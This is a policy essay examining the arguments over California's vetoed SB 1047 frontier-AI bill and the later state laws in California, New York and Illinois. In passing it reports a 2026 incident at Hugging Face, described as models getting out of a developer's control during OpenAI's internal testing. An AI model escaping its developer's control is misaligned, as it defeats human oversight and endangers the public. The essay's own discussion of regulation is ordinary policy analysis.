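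He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. By covering only the largest and most expensive ones, it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would hold a large model to strict standards even when it performed the most basic functions.

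The first criticism has some merit. Size is an imperfect proxy for danger, so a size threshold will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. Critics worried that the bill would come to do both as training methods improved (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Earlier versions of SB 1047 covered smaller models that performed as well as large ones and exempted large models without hazardous capabilities, but legislators removed both provisions before the bill reached Newsom. He could have asked for them back, though critics had attacked the exemption as unworkable. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. A crude threshold does less harm in that law because the duties are lighter, but it would create much the same false sense of security.

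So far, the models with the most alarming published safety ratings have been large general ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is only weak evidence against Newsom's warning about small models, because the companies that publish these ratings mostly test their flagship models.

His second criticism applies better to harms the bill doesn't cover. The setting matters a great deal when a model sorts job applications or reads medical scans, because a regulator can identify the employer or hospital and set rules for it. But someone planning an attack would probably use the same chatbot as a student doing homework. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began during OpenAI's internal testing of an unreleased model, before the company had put it to any use that a regulator could have classified as high-risk.

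Newsom's complaint about "basic functions" also overlooks that the bill placed its duties on the developer, once for each model, and not on every business that used the model. The sponsors' explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that firms building applications would have few new duties or none. A shop that used a large model to answer customers' emails would have been affected only if its supplier raised prices.

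Newsom opened his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He warned of "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, but did not estimate what compliance would cost or how many companies it would affect. This is a noticeable gap, since he asked for policy based on "empirical evidence and science" in the same message.

### Why developers might take too little care

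Most of the people a catastrophe would hurt have no contract with the developer and no say in how much it spends on safety. Liability only partly corrects this, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Anthropic conceded the general point in its August 2024 letter, describing catastrophic risks as the ones the market was least likely to handle well by itself.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two rivals each find a flaw that would take two months to fix. If only one delays its release, it loses $2 billion in sales to the other. Each therefore has a commercial reason to release early whatever the other does, but if both do so, neither gains an advantage and the public gets two flawed models. A legal duty that binds both companies lets them delay without losing sales to each other.

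Opponents can reply that developers already take precautions without a law, because a disaster would ruin their reputations. Anthropic and OpenAI have indeed both added safeguards to models before they had proof of danger, and OpenAI slowed the release of Astra over its hacking ability. But there is also evidence of backsliding, such as Anthropic's decision to narrow a security commitment about a week before a launch. In 2024 Anthropic complained that some companies had not adopted safety policies and that others were vague about them. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups argued that companies had "broken the public trust time and again". Competition evidently doesn't always override caution, but a voluntary system protects the public only as well as its least careful company does, and a law would make the most difference to that company.

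Developers also know more about their models than anyone else. Economists of law often argue that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply. For a dangerous model, that is usually the company, which can test and retrain it. The same knowledge lets the company hide bad results. In June 2024, current and former staff of frontier AI companies warned in an open letter, quoted by the Assembly committee, that their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

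Representative Zoe Lofgren thought that even developers knew too little. In a letter to Wiener published by House Science Committee Democrats, she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill relied on standards and tests that did not yet exist. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to reject any duty to investigate, since the science will develop faster if the companies with the best access to the models have to do some of it.

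In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is weak evidence of danger, because it was a prediction and because calling a product dangerous also makes it sound impressive. But having signed it makes it awkward for those companies to argue that checking their models for catastrophic risks would be an unreasonable burden.

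### Regulating uses instead of models

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected that SB 1047 regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". It argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, not with a developer who could not foresee it. A general model has millions of uses, almost all of them harmless, and only the user knows which one they intend. Existing law forbids murder, hacking and fraud, whatever tools a criminal uses.

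Rules about use work best on people who can be found and who have something to lose. A hospital that misuses a diagnostic model may lose its licence, so it has good reason to be careful. A terrorist already faces the heaviest penalties the law provides, so adding another for misusing AI would change little. And if a model acts against everyone's wishes, no user intended the harm. In the latter two cases, the developer may be the last law-abiding party able to prevent the harm.

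Safeguards outside AI development can also reduce these risks. A utility can secure its control systems, and suppliers of dangerous materials can check who is buying them. These measures have an advantage over rules for developers because they would also work against an attacker who used no AI. But SB 1047 and its successors did not prevent legislators from adopting both approaches, and Newsom said he signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month he vetoed SB 1047.

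### The burden on open-weight models

Some of the objections about open-weight models concerned the duty to be able to shut a model down. Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would build on a model "if the developer could pull the plug at any time". By then, legislators had limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported the bill, pointed this out in *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter to Li, who had raised the same fear. Customers who reach a model through the developer's servers could always lose access to it, with or without SB 1047. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in 2026, when the Commerce Department reportedly shut them down.

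According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener argued that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening open models. He cited the amendment on shutdowns and another that exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

Those changes protected people who use open models much more than companies that release them. The ban on unreasonably risky releases would still have applied, and it would have weighed more heavily on open developers. Whatever the bill's wording, they cannot fix or withdraw copies already downloaded, so they have to judge the risk correctly before release.

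Restricting open models would do substantial harm, because many small companies depend on them. Lofgren cited a July 2024 report from a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the government to monitor open models and not restrict them for the time being, but that advice was based on the models of 2024. Unlike a size threshold alone, a duty that varied with tested capability would distinguish an open model worth protecting, such as one that helps a small business write software, from one that could take a beginner most of the way to a weapon.

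### Whether the rules favour large companies

Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. If a safety programme costs $5 million, it adds 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but half a percent to the cost of a $1 billion run. A new company just above the threshold would therefore pay ten times as much as an established rival, relative to what each spends on training.

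The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, thought the bill would entrench the largest developers. The original developer was mostly responsible for derivative models, so a start-up could avoid the bill's main duties by building on an established company's model instead of training its own.

Both effects are real but small compared with the cost of computing, which already keeps most companies out. A start-up that cannot afford a $100 million training run would have had no duties. Wiener also tried to offset these effects. The June version required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, and it included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The later state laws address the problem more directly by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

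OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 or complained about it, which is evidence against the suspicion that it would have benefited the largest companies. That suspicion deserves more weight now that leading developers draft their own bills, as Anthropic did in October 2026, because a company can support rules that it already follows and a newcomer does not.

### Foreign developers and national policy

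NetChoice (2024) and other trade groups asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing in part that California should not copy Europe, which they accused of stifling its technology sector through regulation. They added that some of the bill's mandates went beyond the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2024) was more worried about China. In a letter to Wiener dated 21 August, it argued that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its lead, while a state law could drive engineers out of California.

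Lofgren had likewise warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. She cited Meta, which had just decided not to release some advanced models in Europe. Meta's dispute there was mainly about training on Europeans' personal data under privacy law, so it is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a duty to test for catastrophic risks.

Wiener called the warning that companies would leave California a "tired argument", because the bill covered anyone who offered services to Californians, wherever their headquarters were. This answers the warning for companies that need Californian customers, but not for a foreign laboratory that posts a model's weights online for free. China's DeepSeek did that with R1 four months after the veto, and no American court could have recalled the copies.

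How much this weakens the case for a domestic duty depends on how far the foreign models lag behind American ones. If they take nine months to match the American frontier, precautions on American models provide nine months of protection. That time is valuable against hacking because software companies can use it to find and fix the flaws that the next open model will be able to exploit. It is less valuable against biological weapons because defenders often have no equivalent of a software patch.

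OpenAI also argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks because they have the specialists, and that states hiring from the same small pool would spread scarce expertise more thinly. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The reply was rhetorically effective, but OpenAI's objection was about who should regulate, so it would have applied to even a perfectly drafted state law.

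Waiting for federal rules is risky because they may not come. OpenAI's letter cited President Biden's executive order on AI as part of the federal effort, and President Trump revoked the order five months later. Anthropic had agreed that AI safety might in theory be a federal matter, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

### The predictions of 2024

| Prediction | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
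|---|---|---|
| Models might gain the bill's extreme capabilities in "the next couple of years", and serious misuse might be possible in one to three | The bill's sponsors; Anthropic | Largely right about capability. No known disaster on the scale the bills describe |
| Smaller, specialised models may become as dangerous as large ones | Newsom | No clear case, but few public tests of such models |
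| Companies will leave California or withhold models there | Lofgren; OpenAI | Untested, because SB 1047 never took effect. The much lighter SB 53 has not driven out OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Developers will stop releasing open models | Lofgren | Untested for the same reason |
| States will produce a patchwork of laws | OpenAI | Wrong so far, since three states have nearly identical laws. California's November proposals could change that |
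| Congress will not act in time | Anthropic | Right so far |

Lofgren was justified in calling the dangers hypothetical in August 2024, and even the bill's sponsors agreed that no model yet had the capabilities it described. Two years later, OpenAI has rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, and Anthropic judges that its best models could meaningfully help a beginner make a known chemical or biological weapon. Test results now support the concern about dangerous models, at least as far as capability is concerned.

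Politicians sometimes claim more than that. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of Illinois's SB 315, said the harms were no longer theoretical and cited an "AI-inspired" mass shooting and an attack on a municipal water utility that used AI. Both are serious, but ordinary guns are not among the weapons covered by laws of this kind, and the utility attack would count only if the model had acted without meaningful human oversight and the damage had been enormous. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence because it showed models getting out of a developer's control, though it still fell far short of a catastrophe.

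The sponsors' success at forecasting does not prove that their bill would have worked. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was insecure, or might equally have missed the flaw, as OpenAI's own engineers did. The opponents' forecasts of economic damage can't be tested either, because the governor vetoed the bill.

### How positions had changed by 2026

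OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported Illinois's SB 315 as it went through the legislature in 2026. Anthropic also supported the bill, and its representatives attended the signing. The bill passed the state House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

OpenAI presented this as a new way to reach the same goal. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its global affairs team, told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel" by aligning their laws. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. Three matching laws would then be nearly as convenient for them as one federal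 law.

The bills had changed more than the companies' positions. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2025 that state legislators put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability after the fight over SB 1047. SB 315 contains neither a general duty of reasonable care nor a ban on risky releases, so a company could consistently oppose SB 1047 and support SB 315. But SB 315 requires yearly outside audits, which California and New York had dropped. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill anyway, which suggests that the largest developers now find audits tolerable.

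CSIS sees signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks. Some of SB 1047's opponents in Congress have gone further. Representative Scott Peters was one of the eight Californians who wrote to Newsom opposing the bill in August 2024, according to a later letter from House Science Committee Democrats. In July 2026 he cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. He can argue, as OpenAI can, that he always wanted the federal government to regulate AI safety.

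### What the public was asked

Polls on SB 1047 gave different results depending on who wrote the question. The bill's sponsors cited 77 percent support among California voters, from a poll that asked about requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned a poll that found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. Its question described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups, and the possibility that companies would take jobs out of the state.

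The Chamber's wording was more misleading than the sponsors', because the bill did not cover the great majority of start-ups. But the sponsors' question left out everything controversial, including the release ban and the possible effect on open models. The polls show that people like safety tests and dislike bureaucrats fining small businesses. They are poor evidence of what voters thought about imposing a duty of reasonable care on a handful of very large companies, an idea few people had considered before they were polled.

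### Putting resilience first

Some researchers think the debate focuses too much on the model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue for a broad set of defences in which societal resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". Resilience here means society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents, for instance through better-secured infrastructure or faster detection of disease outbreaks.

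They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt society can rely on making models safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them. Two of them set out much of the underlying view a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species.

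Suppose 100 attacks would otherwise succeed, 30 of them with help from models that a law covers. A duty on developers that stopped 80 percent of those 30 would prevent 24 attacks, or fewer if some attackers switched to foreign models. Resilience measures that halved every attacker's chance of success would prevent more attacks (50), whichever model the attackers used. Doing both would prevent 62, so the duty would still prevent 12 attacks that resilience measures alone would not.

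Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations change much more slowly than AI does. That is a problem for their own proposal, because resilience depends on thousands of hospitals, utilities and public agencies, many of which still run old software. A duty on developers has to change the behaviour of only about five companies, so it could take effect sooner. Without a tax or levy on developers, the public would also pay most of the cost of resilience.

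The two approaches can support each other. Defenders prepare better if they know what the newest models can do, and they will often learn this first from a developer's tests or incident reports. The 2024 debate mostly overlooked this benefit of disclosure laws. For example, a utility that learns in March about a new kind of automated attack can fix its systems before an open model makes the same attack available to everyone in December.
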